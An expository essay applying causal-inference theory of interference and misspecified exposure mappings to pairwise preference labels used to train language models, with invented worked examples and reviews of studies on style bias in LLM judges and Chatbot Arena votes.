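# Misspecified exposure mappings for partner effects in pairwise preference labels

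## Preference pairs, partner effects and exposure mappings

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these labels and train on them. They use the labels because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer.

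A preference label compares two responses rather than grading the winner on its own, so a response that wins against a weak alternative may lose against a strong one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. Estimating how a feature such as length affects the chance that a response (the focal response) wins therefore requires accounting for the response it is compared with (the partner). The statistical theory of interference deals with outcomes that depend, as this one does, on what happens to someone or something else.

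### How raters produce the labels, and what the labels train

According to Lambert, the largest recent sets of human preference labels that a developer has released for training come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer line. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the latest in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations, had two models from a pool of 17 answer each prompt, and asked three to five annotators to compare the responses on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. The scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees no difference must still favor one response. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, and the team removed every sample on which any annotator did so. For each remaining sample, they kept the three annotations that agreed most, discarded the sample if those three lay more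 than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average. This left 40,476 samples.

Much preference data is collected more loosely than this. For example, a user types a query, sees two candidate responses and picks one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this opportunistic collection and contrast it with randomised experiments. In other cases raters rank several responses at once, and engineers often break the ranking into pairs, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. When raters answer on a graded scale, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training.

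*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes two uses for labelled preference pairs. In the classical approach, developers fit a reward model that scores each response. They typically use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-scoring responses. In direct preference optimization, they skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs.

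*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still follows the classical route. It runs reinforcement learning against an off-the-shelf reward model and gathers no new human labels. A flaw in the labels behind such a reward model can therefore affect a language model whose developers never saw the pairs. Even a small flaw can matter, because errors that look minor in the reward model can grow under strong optimisation, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

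### The label as a potential outcome

In causal inference, a potential outcome is the outcome a unit would show under a given treatment, whether or not it ever receives that treatment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the idea to preference labels. Each rater has a potential label L(x; y, y′) for every prompt x and every pair of responses y and y′. It equals 1 if the rater would choose y and 0 if they would choose y′. The treatment is the triple of prompt and two responses. A dataset contains only the label for the triple that the rater judged.

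To learn about the missing labels from the observed ones, they need three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded label is the rater's potential label for the triple in the record. (A display that cut off the end of one response would break it.) Unconfoundedness means that the triple a rater receives is unrelated to how that rater would have judged any triple. Positivity means that every triple has some chance of turning up. Given all three,

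P(L(x; y, y′) = 1) = P(L = 1 | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′),

where the capital letters stand for what the dataset contains. In words, the share of raters who chose y over y′ among those who saw the pair is the share who would have chosen it had everyone seen it.

Unconfoundedness is easy to violate when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask niche questions, get responses full of jargon, and also happen to like jargon. They then simulated a related problem with an augmented version of the HH-RLHF preference dataset, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the rater's objective matched the type of prompt perfectly in training, all three reward models they tested scored just below 55% accuracy on the combinations left out of training, where guessing would give 50%.

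Positivity is even harder to satisfy, since almost all possible pairs of texts never appear in any dataset. The proposed remedy is to assume that a response's reward depends on the text only through a list of features such as correctness, style and length. Under this assumption, called latent sufficiency, only every combination of features has to appear in the data. Even that can be hard to satisfy when features are correlated. In a further experiment, labels were generated from a fixed formula in two features, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the correlation between them was varied in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs similar to the training data, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was reversed. The labels were artificial, but the problem is plausible in practice, since the two features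 have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset from which the pairs were taken.

L may not be fixed for a given rater. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result is reason enough to work with each response's probability of being chosen, averaged over raters and occasions, rather than fixed verdicts.

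### Interference and exposure mappings

If the treatment is the whole triple, the partner is part of what the rater receives, and there is no interference. Interference arises when the analyst treats each response as a separate unit and asks, for example, how adding a cited source to a response changes its chance of being chosen. The outcome for one response then depends on the features of the other response in the pair.

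This dependence of one unit's outcome on another unit's treatment is called interference. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, illustrate it with advertising: a teenager who sees an advertisement for designer clothes may pass it on to a friend, whose purchases then depend on an advertisement aimed at someone else. Standard causal inference assumes that there is no interference. Without that assumption, a unit's outcome may depend on everyone's treatment, which is how Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, defines treatment response. With N units and two treatments, each unit then has 2^N potential outcomes, and an experiment reveals only one of them.

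An exposure mapping cuts the number down by reducing everything that might affect a unit's outcome to a short summary, called the exposure. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, write the mapping as a function f(z, θ_i), where z lists the treatments of all units and θ_i holds relevant traits of unit i, such as its ties in a social network. In the vaccine case, a person's exposure might be that three quarters of their neighbours are vaccinated, regardless of which ones.

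An exposure mapping can retain as little as the unit's own treatment, which amounts to assuming no interference. At the other extreme, it can treat every possible assignment as a separate exposure for every unit. That mapping cannot be wrong, but Aronow and Samii point out that it is useless for estimating average effects of exposures, because no two situations count as alike. The analyst has to choose a mapping between these extremes by judging how far the interference reaches.

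The judgement is right if the following condition holds. For every unit i and every two possible assignments z and z′,

if f(z, θ_i) = f(z′, θ_i), then y_i(z) = y_i(z′),

where y_i(z) is the outcome of unit i under assignment z. Equal exposure implies equal outcome. A mapping that satisfies this is correctly specified, and a mapping that gives the same summary to two situations with different outcomes is misspecified. One counterexample is enough.

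Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, observes that researchers use a mapping both to pick out the aspect of the situation that interests them and to assert that nothing else matters. A mapping can serve the first purpose well even if the assertion is false. For example, a researcher can study how vaccination protects other members of a household without believing that infection never passes between households. Likewise, an analyst may have good reason to ask about the partner's length without any reason to think that a rater notices only length.

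### A response pair as two interfering units

The literature on interference covers people in networks, towns and schools. Its application to response pairs here is derived from the definitions above, so the claims about pairs that follow should not be taken as published results.

The two responses in a comparison are the units. A response's features are its treatment, and its outcome is whether the rater chooses it. Interference comes from the features of its partner, the other response in the pair. The nearest classical setting is a population of two-person households in which each person affects only the other. The analogy assumes that a rater's choice does not depend on earlier pairs in the same session. This assumption may fail, because a rater who has just read ten padded answers could well be less patient with another.

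An exposure in this setting consists of the focal response's own features and a summary of the partner, such as "partner is long". Correct specification means that, for a fixed prompt and focal response, any two partners with the same summary leave the focal response with the same chance of being chosen. This is a strong assumption for a summary like "long", which groups a careful derivation with a page of filler. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's latent sufficiency is the same type of condition, applied to the reward of each response separately. It is more plausible because their list of features can be as long as necessary.

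Pairs also differ from households in that a rater who must choose picks exactly one response, so the two chances of being chosen sum to one. A change in the partner that raises the focal response's chance by five percentage points lowers the partner's own chance by five points. The partner effect on one response is therefore the other response's own effect with the sign reversed.

Under forced choice, an assumption of no interference is hardly ever tenable. Suppose each response's chance of being chosen depended only on its own features. The two chances must sum to one for every possible pairing. If the left-hand response is replaced, the right-hand response's chance stays the same, because by assumption it doesn't depend on the left, so the left-hand chance must stay the same too. The same argument applies when the right-hand response is replaced, so features would have no effect on either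 chance. If raters prefer some responses to others at all, there is therefore interference, and the only open question is how well a given summary captures it.

A response may also do better on the left of the screen than on the right, even though the two responses' chances of being preferred sum to one within any single display. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar allow for this in their notation. Wang and colleagues find little sign of it overall, with a mean preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

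Forced choice is common but not universal. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), human preference datasets seldom let raters express indifference. However, Arena, a public site where users compare models, offers a tie, and the five-point scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes "about the same". When ties are allowed, the probabilities of a tie and of a win for each response sum to one, so one response can become more likely to win without its partner becoming less likely to, if ties become less likely. Dropping the ties makes the two win probabilities sum to one again. Wang and colleagues do something similar when they exclude samples with an average preference of zero from reward-model training. But whether a pair ends in a tie depends on both responses, so the remaining pairs are a selected sample.

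### An example with invented numbers

A small example makes it possible to follow the arithmetic from here on. All of its numbers are invented. Take a fixed prompt and a focal response that is short and plain, under forced choice and with no effect of position. Its chance of being chosen is

0.50 + 0.05a − 0.20s + w(0.12 − 0.10s),

where a = 1 if the partner is long, s = 1 if the partner is heavily formatted (headings, bullet points, bold type), and w = 1 if the focal response cites a source. Each variable is otherwise 0. No partner cites a source. Half of the partners are long, and 80% of the long partners but only 20% of the short ones are heavily formatted.

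| Partner | Share of all partners | Focal response's chance, no source cited (w = 0) | Focal response's chance, source cited (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain | 40% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Short, formatted | 10% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Long, plain | 10% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Long, formatted | 40% | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The top left entry is 0.50 because the two responses there match on every feature in the example. Raters in this example slightly dislike length. At a given level of formatting, the focal response's chance of being chosen is 0.05 higher against a long partner than against a short one, so under forced choice length lowers the partner's chance by 0.05. Raters like formatting much more than they dislike length. Formatting raises the partner's chance by 0.20 against a focal response without a source and by 0.30 against one with a source. The own effect of citing a source also depends on the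 partner, and is 0.12 against a plain partner and 0.02 against a formatted one.

If the analyst records only the partner's length, the mapping returns a and discards s. It is then misspecified, because for a focal response without a source, "partner is long" covers one situation in which the chance is 0.55 and another in which it is 0.35. Recording both a and s would fix this by construction. Drawing partners at random would make the choice of partner independent of the rater, as unconfoundedness requires, but it would not fix the mapping, because it assigns whole texts, and in this pool length usually comes with formatting. Comparing long with short partners therefore estimates what Sävje calls an expected exposure effect, an average over the formatting that partners of each length happen to have.

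## How a partner summary goes wrong, and the evidence that raters react to more than length or quality

The analyst in the invented example recorded the partner's length but not its formatting, although raters reacted to both. Style is easy to leave out because much of it is hard to measure. A script can count headings and bullet points, but someone has to judge how confident or flattering a response sounds. An analyst who records only the partner's quality makes the same mistake if raters prefer a confident response to a hesitant one that is just as good.

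A partner summary can go wrong in four ways. The analyst can omit a feature, record one in the wrong form, overlook a text that influences the rater, or divide partners into more kinds than the data can support.

### Wrong form, wrong influences and too much detail

Suppose raters do not mind length until a response no longer fits on their screen, at about 600 words, and then penalise it. If an analyst summarises each comparison by the difference in length, a 300-word response with a 500-word partner has the same exposure as a 500-word response with a 700-word partner. But only the 700-word partner is too long for the screen, so the response facing it has a better chance of winning, which the difference in length does not capture. Recording the focal response's own length as well would help, because the analyst could then work out the partner's length. The analyst could still go wrong by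 fitting a straight line where the true relation has a jump.

The analyst may also be wrong about which texts affect a rater's choice. Earlier pairs in the same session may influence it. A rater who ranks four responses at once may place one above another partly because of the remaining two. If an engineer breaks that ranking into six pairs, each record names only one partner and omits the other two responses.

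Xu and Forastiere (2026), in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, separate errors in the interference set, the units whose treatment can affect an outcome, from errors in the function that combines their treatments. A researcher who assumes that only a person's friends matter, when friends of friends matter too, has the wrong set. A researcher who counts treated friends, when it matters which friends are treated, can have the right set but has the wrong function. In response pairs, by the same distinction, a missing style feature and a badly scaled length are errors in the function, because the partner is in the set but the summary loses something about it. An earlier comparison that affects the label is a missing member of the set.

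Xu and Forastiere show that a researcher who leaves out part of the interference set can still estimate a weighted average of the effects of the part they kept, provided the two parts vary independently. Otherwise, the estimate mixes the effects of both parts. A developer can make response pairs nearly independent of earlier comparisons by shuffling the order in which each rater sees them, but shuffling doesn't separate style from length, since both belong to the same text.

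Adding every doubtful influence to the set can introduce error. Weinstein and Nevo (2024), in *Causal inference with misspecified network interference structure*, point out that a network with superfluous links is still correct as long as the researcher keeps each neighbour's treatment separate, but that the extra links can make a summary of the neighbours wrong. In a ranked list of four, for example, an analyst might record the average length of the other three responses. If raters compare each response only with its closest rival, the two irrelevant responses distort the average.

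The remaining fault is excessive detail. A summary that is finer than necessary is still correctly specified, but few comparisons share any one exposure value. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons. If we treat the left-hand response as the focal one and describe each response by four yes-or-no features, there are 16 kinds of response and 256 kinds of pair, with about 158 comparisons for each kind of pair if they are spread evenly. A share estimated from 158 comparisons has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 5.6 points, which is larger than the five-point effect of partner length in the invented example. With five levels per feature, there would be 390,625 kinds of pair, or nearly ten for every comparison.

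### Bias against variance

In *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off in a simulation. They placed 400 units in a network with an average of four ties each and treated 10% of the units at random. They estimated the average difference between treating everyone and treating no one. The table gives their results for a case where only direct neighbours' treatment spills over and the true difference is 58.12.

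| What the mapping records | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own treatment only (too coarse) | −23.33 | 19.06 | 30.12 |
| Own treatment and direct neighbours (correct) | 1.29 | 36.66 | 36.68 |
| Also neighbours of neighbours (too fine) | 3.90 | 44.14 | 44.30 |

The coarse mapping misses 40% of the effect on average, yet it has the smallest root-mean-square error, which combines bias and spread. It also did best in two of the other three cases that Aronow and colleagues simulated. In the fourth, where spillovers were negative and reached neighbours of neighbours, the mapping with direct neighbours did best, although it too was coarser than the true mapping.

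The table doesn't support coarse summaries in general, because a larger sample reduces the standard deviation but not the bias, as Aronow and colleagues note. If the standard deviations fell with the square root of the sample size, the correct mapping would overtake the coarse one at roughly 720 units. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, so for a summary with only a handful of values, leaving out a feature that raters care about is probably more dangerous than adding one they ignore. Adding ignored features becomes relatively more dangerous once there are hundreds of exposure values.

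### Changing a response's style while holding its quality fixed

The most direct way to test whether raters react to style is to change the style of one response, keep its quality the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with language-model judges, which developers use in place of human raters to label training data and evaluate models.

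One study took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions, and recorded which answer each of four open-weight judges preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. When the judges compared the pairs again, they changed their verdict in an average of 35.5% of cases for assertive rewrites, 35.2% for wordier ones and 34.9% for sycophantic ones. Larger judges were not clearly more resistant. With assertive rewrites, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters changed its verdict in 25.5% of cases, and a Llama model with 70 billion did so in 42.5%.

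The answer that originally won stayed the same, and only its partner's style changed. A mapping that records only the partner's quality gives the old and new partners the same summary. If the rewrite left quality unchanged and caused the flip, the pair is a counterexample to that mapping.

Both conditions are open to doubt. MT-Bench answers are open-ended, so no automatic check can confirm that a rewrite left their quality unchanged. The main results also don't include a flip rate for a neutral paraphrase, which would show how many verdicts change after any rewriting. The prolixity result is weak evidence against a mapping that records both quality and length, because wordier answers are usually longer.

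In a further experiment to address the worry about quality, Tripathi and colleagues built a set of 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a script can check, and told the judges to assess only whether a response followed them. When both responses followed all three, the judges still tended to prefer the one with the distracting style, and declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of comparisons. When the team gave an assertive tone to responses that broke some of the instructions, the two larger judges picked the compliant response much less often, especially if the other response broke only one or two instructions.

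These results count strongly against a quality-only mapping for these judges, at least if quality means compliance with the instructions and doesn't include a confident tone. Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and those models climbed considerably in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts.

### Why pairwise judging produces more flips

The same judges also scored MT-Bench answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Under this pointwise protocol, the rewrites changed which answer came out ahead in only about 9% of cases. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging is more vulnerable to distracting features. The gap between 35% and 9% does not establish the stronger claim that a judge values a response differently when it sees the partner.

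Suppose a judge values one response at 5.1 and another at 4.9, regardless of what appears beside them. Rewriting the weaker response more assertively raises its value to 5.2. If the judge must choose between the two, its verdict flips. If it gives whole-number scores, both responses get a 5 before and after the rewrite. The protocols disagree even though neither response affects the other's value. The tie rates fit this explanation. When both responses followed every instruction, the judges gave them identical scores in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases but rarely declared a tie when comparing them directly.

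*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how unstable close verdicts can be. The study uses 29 tasks, each with two good responses, and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each task, each judge compared the two responses 50 times, in random order, and scored each response separately 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same pair. The mean gap between the two responses' scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale.

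The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight tasks above 20%, and one task reached 56%. A small change in style could easily change the verdict on such unstable tasks, whether or not the partner affects how a judge values a response. Rewording the judge's instructions, which are not part of the pair, without changing their meaning also changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

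Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, so the average flip rate is probably higher than on ordinary pairs. The small score gaps may understate real differences, because both sets of responses averaged above 9 out of 10, which leaves a judge little room to separate them. Anyone who repeats the rewriting experiment should still collect each verdict more than once, because in Yagubyan's data a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

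*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) is older but offers better evidence that the partner can change a judge's assessment. The study used 319 pairs in which one response looks good but fails to follow the instruction, and measured how often a judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Scores each response separately | Compares the pair directly | Compares after assessing both responses in view | Compares after assessing each response alone |
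|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35% | 36.05% | 37.62% | 54.23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 68.65% | 78.06% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 86.21% | 86.21% |

Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by its probability, which gave fractional scores, so rounding cannot explain the gap between the first two columns of figures. Random noise alone cannot explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy of only 36% either, since noise would move it towards 50%.

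In both of the last two columns, the judge writes an assessment of each response and then makes a forced choice, but in only one can it see the other response while it writes. Hiding the partner at that stage raised accuracy by almost 17 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by more than nine for GPT-4o-mini. Forced choice cannot explain the difference, because both conditions use it. The most natural explanation is that these judges assessed a response differently when they could see its partner, although splitting the work into separate steps may have helped in other ways.

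The difference was zero for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures for 2024 judges are a weak guide to current ones. Even in 2024, seeing both responses was not always harmful. On 1,131 human judgements from MT-Bench, where neither response was designed to mislead, GPT-4o agreed with people 69.41% of the time when it compared the pair and 52.29% when it scored the answers separately. Part of that gap may again come from ties between whole-number scores.

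### When a third response changes the verdict

When a rater ranks several responses, each response has more than one partner. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the additional responses affect how a judge ranks a given pair, using prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and two Llama 3 models as judges. Each judge ranked responses A and B together with a third response, C, and then with D in place of C. If the verdict between A and B depended only on those two, replacing C with D would not change it. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

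The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of samples for the smaller judge and 7.1% for the larger when the third response was at the end of the list. These figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when it was at the front. If the third response caused these reversals, a pair taken from a longer ranking has the wrong interference set, however carefully the analyst describes the partner.

Some of the reversals would probably have occurred anyway. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the order of A and B changes when a judge ranks the same three responses twice. Yagubyan's 13.6% is the share of verdicts that depart from the majority. Two runs can disagree when either departs from it, so a flip rate of that size allows up to about 25% of repeated verdicts to disagree. The judges and the responses were different, so we cannot simply subtract one figure from the other, but reversal rates between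 7% and 17% are not, by themselves, evidence that the third response matters. The increase when that response comes first is more suggestive, since there is no obvious reason for rerun noise to be so much greater in that order.

A related test compares three responses two at a time. The smaller judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of samples, and the larger judge did so in 7.6%. A consistent set of scores, one per response, could not produce this pattern, so the pattern would be evidence against a mapping that reduces each partner to a single score. The same objection about noise applies, however.

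### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

These results on language-model judges may not hold for people. Tripathi and colleagues describe the preference for an assertive tone as consistent with biases that earlier work found in human raters, but their own experiments included none. The most extensive evidence on people comes from votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts.

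In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the site's ranking method. That method is a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has one strength coefficient. They extended it to

log-odds that the left-hand answer wins = β_left − β_right + γ · z,

where the β terms are the strengths of the two models, z lists the style differences between the two answers, and γ gives the weight of each difference. The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

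For length, they divide the difference between the two answers by their combined length, because the same raw difference matters less when both answers are long. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, yet both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Dividing by the combined length gives about 0.02 for the long pair and 0.33 for the short one. This seems sensible, but it is still an assumption about how voters perceive length. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, uses a different normalisation for its length-controlled win rates.

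Among the style factors, length had a much larger effect than the formatting features. Controlling for style changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

This is evidence that voters respond to something the model's name does not capture, but weaker evidence that they respond to style itself. The strength coefficient represents a model's average quality, not the quality of the particular answer, and a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. Li and colleagues raise this objection, noting that a reasoning question may call for a step-by-step explanation, which makes the answer both longer and better. Because they did not control for the quality of each answer, their analysis counts against a mapping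 that records only which model wrote the partner, but does not rule out a mapping that records only the partner's quality. They hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would be a much better test.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the earlier list of style features, because LMArena suspected that style goes beyond layout and length. LMArena cautions that this analysis is also observational, and that positive sentiment may simply accompany better answers. Other organisations have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes a style-control method and an analysis of how style affects users' preferences.

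Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* comes closer to an experiment on people. They generated answers with deliberate flaws, including factual errors, and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. They found that evaluators could put presentation ahead of accuracy. Because the flaws were deliberate, the researchers knew which answers were wrong and did not have to infer quality from the votes. A rewriting experiment with human raters would also need repeated judgements, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people do not always repeat their own choices.

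Arena's more recent votes also show influences from outside the pair. In March 2026, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, so the voter is already partway through a conversation. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favour the left-hand model and models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each effect to its ranking models for text, vision, search and documents.

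Arena draws the two models at random, so the advantage for a familiar organisation is unlikely to come from how the site selects opponents. Voters may like an answer that continues in the same voice, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began. Either way, the focal answer's chance of winning depends on text that appears in neither response, and no description of the partner can account for that.

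## What the estimate measures when the mapping is wrong

Even a full transcript of the partner can leave out text that affects a vote, and an exposure mapping such as "partner is long" leaves out much more. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) proves that experimental data alone cannot validate an exposure mapping. Analysts should therefore assume that their mapping is wrong and ask what the estimate measures anyway. According to Sävje, it measures an average over everything the mapping omits, however much that is.

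### Averaging over what the mapping omits

If a mapping is correct, each unit has one outcome for each exposure, and an effect is the difference between two of these outcomes. A unit may not have a single outcome for each exposure if the mapping is wrong. In the invented example, a focal response without a source could have a 0.55 or 0.35 chance of being preferred over a long partner, depending on the partner's formatting.

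In the version of his paper that appeared in the journal *Biometrika* in 2024, Sävje argues that researchers can, and typically should, keep the mapping as a definition of the effect and drop the claim that nothing else matters. Let Z be the assignment that the experiment draws at random, and let D_i be the exposure that Z gives to unit i. The expected outcome of unit i given exposure d is

ȳ_i(d) = E[y_i(Z) | D_i = d],

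and the expected exposure effect of exposure a relative to exposure b is the average difference over all n units:

τ(a, b) = (1/n) Σ [ȳ_i(a) − ȳ_i(b)].

This definition applies whether or not the mapping is correct. If the mapping is correct, all assignments with the same exposure give the same outcome, so the defined quantity is the ordinary exposure effect.

Sävje does not discuss preference labels, so the application to them here is derived from his results. Suppose each comparison is a unit with a fixed prompt, focal response and rater, and the developer draws the partner at random. Since raters sometimes change their minds, let y_i(Z) be the probability that the rater chooses the focal response over the drawn partner. The label is a noisy measurement of that probability.

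In the example, 80% of long partners are formatted, so the expected outcome against a long partner is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.39. Against a short partner it is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46. The expected exposure effect of having a long partner instead of a short one is therefore −0.07.

The specification error is the gap between the actual outcome and the outcome expected from the exposure alone:

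ε_i = y_i(Z) − ȳ_i(D_i).

The error is 0.35 − 0.39 = −0.04 against a long, formatted partner and 0.55 − 0.39 = 0.16 against a long, plain one. The two errors average to zero when weighted by how often each kind of partner occurs (0.8 × −0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0). Errors within an exposure always average to zero when weighted this way, because ȳ_i(d) is defined as the average from which they deviate.

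Sävje defends the new target by comparing it to the average treatment effect. Researchers once commonly assumed that a treatment had the same effect on everyone. When they came to doubt this, they turned to average treatment effects, which remain well defined however much the effects differ between people. Similarly, the expected exposure effect remains well defined however much situations that share an exposure differ. The comparison is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not show that any particular average is worth knowing. In *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024) accept Sävje's technical results but dispute their practical use.

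### Why the estimate is unbiased

The standard way to estimate an exposure effect comes from survey sampling. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each observed outcome by the probability of the exposure under which it was observed:

τ̂(a, b) = (1/n) Σ 1[D_i = a] Y_i / π_i(a) − (1/n) Σ 1[D_i = b] Y_i / π_i(b).

Here Y_i is the recorded label, π_i(d) is the probability that unit i receives exposure d, and 1[D_i = d] equals 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.

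Dividing by the exposure probability corrects for differences in how often prompts get a long partner. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half are small talk, and the partner is long for 80% of the coding prompts but only 20% of the others. Suppose also that the focal response beats a long partner 30% of the time on coding prompts and 60% of the time in small talk, which averages to 0.45 over all prompts. Because 80% of the comparisons with a long partner come from coding prompts, the unweighted share of wins in those comparisons is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.36. Horvitz–Thompson weights each coding comparison by 1/0.8 and each small-talk comparison by 1/0.2, so both kinds of prompt count equally and the estimate is 0.45 on average.

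The proof of unbiasedness takes one line. For any unit i and exposure d,

Let D_i be unit i's exposure under the chosen mapping, and let π_i(d) = Pr(D_i = d) be positive. The expected value of the inverse-probability-weighted outcome is then E[1[D_i = d] Y_i / π_i(d)] = Pr(D_i = d) × E[Y_i | D_i = d] / π_i(d) = E[Y_i | D_i = d] = ȳ_i(d). This holds even when the mapping is wrong, but ȳ_i(d) is then an average over assignments that share the label d and can produce different outcomes for unit i.

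The first step holds because the term is zero whenever the unit has a different exposure. The second holds because Pr(D_i = d) equals π_i(d). Averaging over units and subtracting gives E[τ̂(a, b)] = τ(a, b). The argument does not require two assignments with the same exposure to have the same outcome, so the estimator is unbiased for the expected exposure effect however badly the mapping is misspecified. Noise in the labels does not bias it either, because a label's expected value is the probability it represents. Sävje acknowledges that Aronow and Samii had essentially derived the result already, but he names the average and makes it the quantity to be estimated.

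An estimate can be unbiased for one effect and badly biased for another, so a claim that a method is unbiased means little unless the analyst names the effect. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) warns that methods which take the mapping as correct give wrong estimates of treatment effects if it is not. In the simulation by Aronow and colleagues, the mapping that recorded only a unit's own treatment had a large bias. They measured that bias against the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, although their experiment treated only 10% of units. These findings are compatible with the unbiasedness of Horvitz–Thompson, which holds for the average effect of a unit's own treatment when about a tenth of the others are treated.

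### The exposure probabilities have to be known

The proof divides by π_i(d), so the analyst needs the true probability of each exposure. In the coding example, an analyst who assumed that half of all partners were long for both kinds of prompt would get 0.36 on average instead of 0.45.

If a developer draws partners at random from a stored pool of responses to each prompt, the analyst can calculate the probability of a long partner by counting the long responses. If a model writes a fresh partner each time, nobody knows that probability in advance, even if the developer chose the model at random. The developer could estimate it by sampling several answers to each prompt, but the result is then only approximately unbiased. When users bring their own prompts and see whatever the service produces, no one has set the probabilities, so the analyst has to model them.

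Some exposures may never occur for certain prompts. If a prompt asks for a one-word answer, a response to it may never be paired with a long one, so its chance of winning against a long partner can't be estimated. The analyst can drop such prompts, but the effect is then an average over only the remaining prompts.

Wang and colleagues discarded comparisons from HelpSteer3-Preference when annotators disagreed too much. If annotators disagree more often when the partner is long, long partners are rarer after filtering, and the original probabilities no longer apply. The remaining comparisons may also differ from the discarded ones in the outcome itself. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, describe a known design as "broken" when missing data are related to the response, and say that the analyst would then have to estimate the probabilities.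 Keeping every comparison and recording why some look unreliable would avoid much of this problem.

### The partner distribution is part of the effect

To compute the estimate, the analyst needs to know how often partners are long but not how often long partners are formatted. The share that are formatted nevertheless determines what the estimate means. In the example, the expected exposure effect of a long partner is

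0.05 − 0.20 × (share of long partners that are formatted − share of short partners that are formatted).

With shares of 80% and 20%, this is −0.07. If the developer drew from a pool in which half the partners of each length were formatted, it would be 0.05. The two estimates differ in sign even though the raters, the focal response and the estimator are the same. Both are unbiased, but they estimate different effects because the definition of the effect includes the pool.

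Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort have an even starker example. Two people share a household, and each of them votes if and only if the other is treated. The researcher doesn't know this and records only each person's own treatment. The average effect of treatment then depends entirely on how the researcher assigns it:

| How the researcher assigns treatment | Average expected effect of own treatment |
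|---|---|
| A coin toss treats exactly one of the two | −1 |
| A coin toss treats both or neither | 1 |
| A separate coin toss for each person | 0 |

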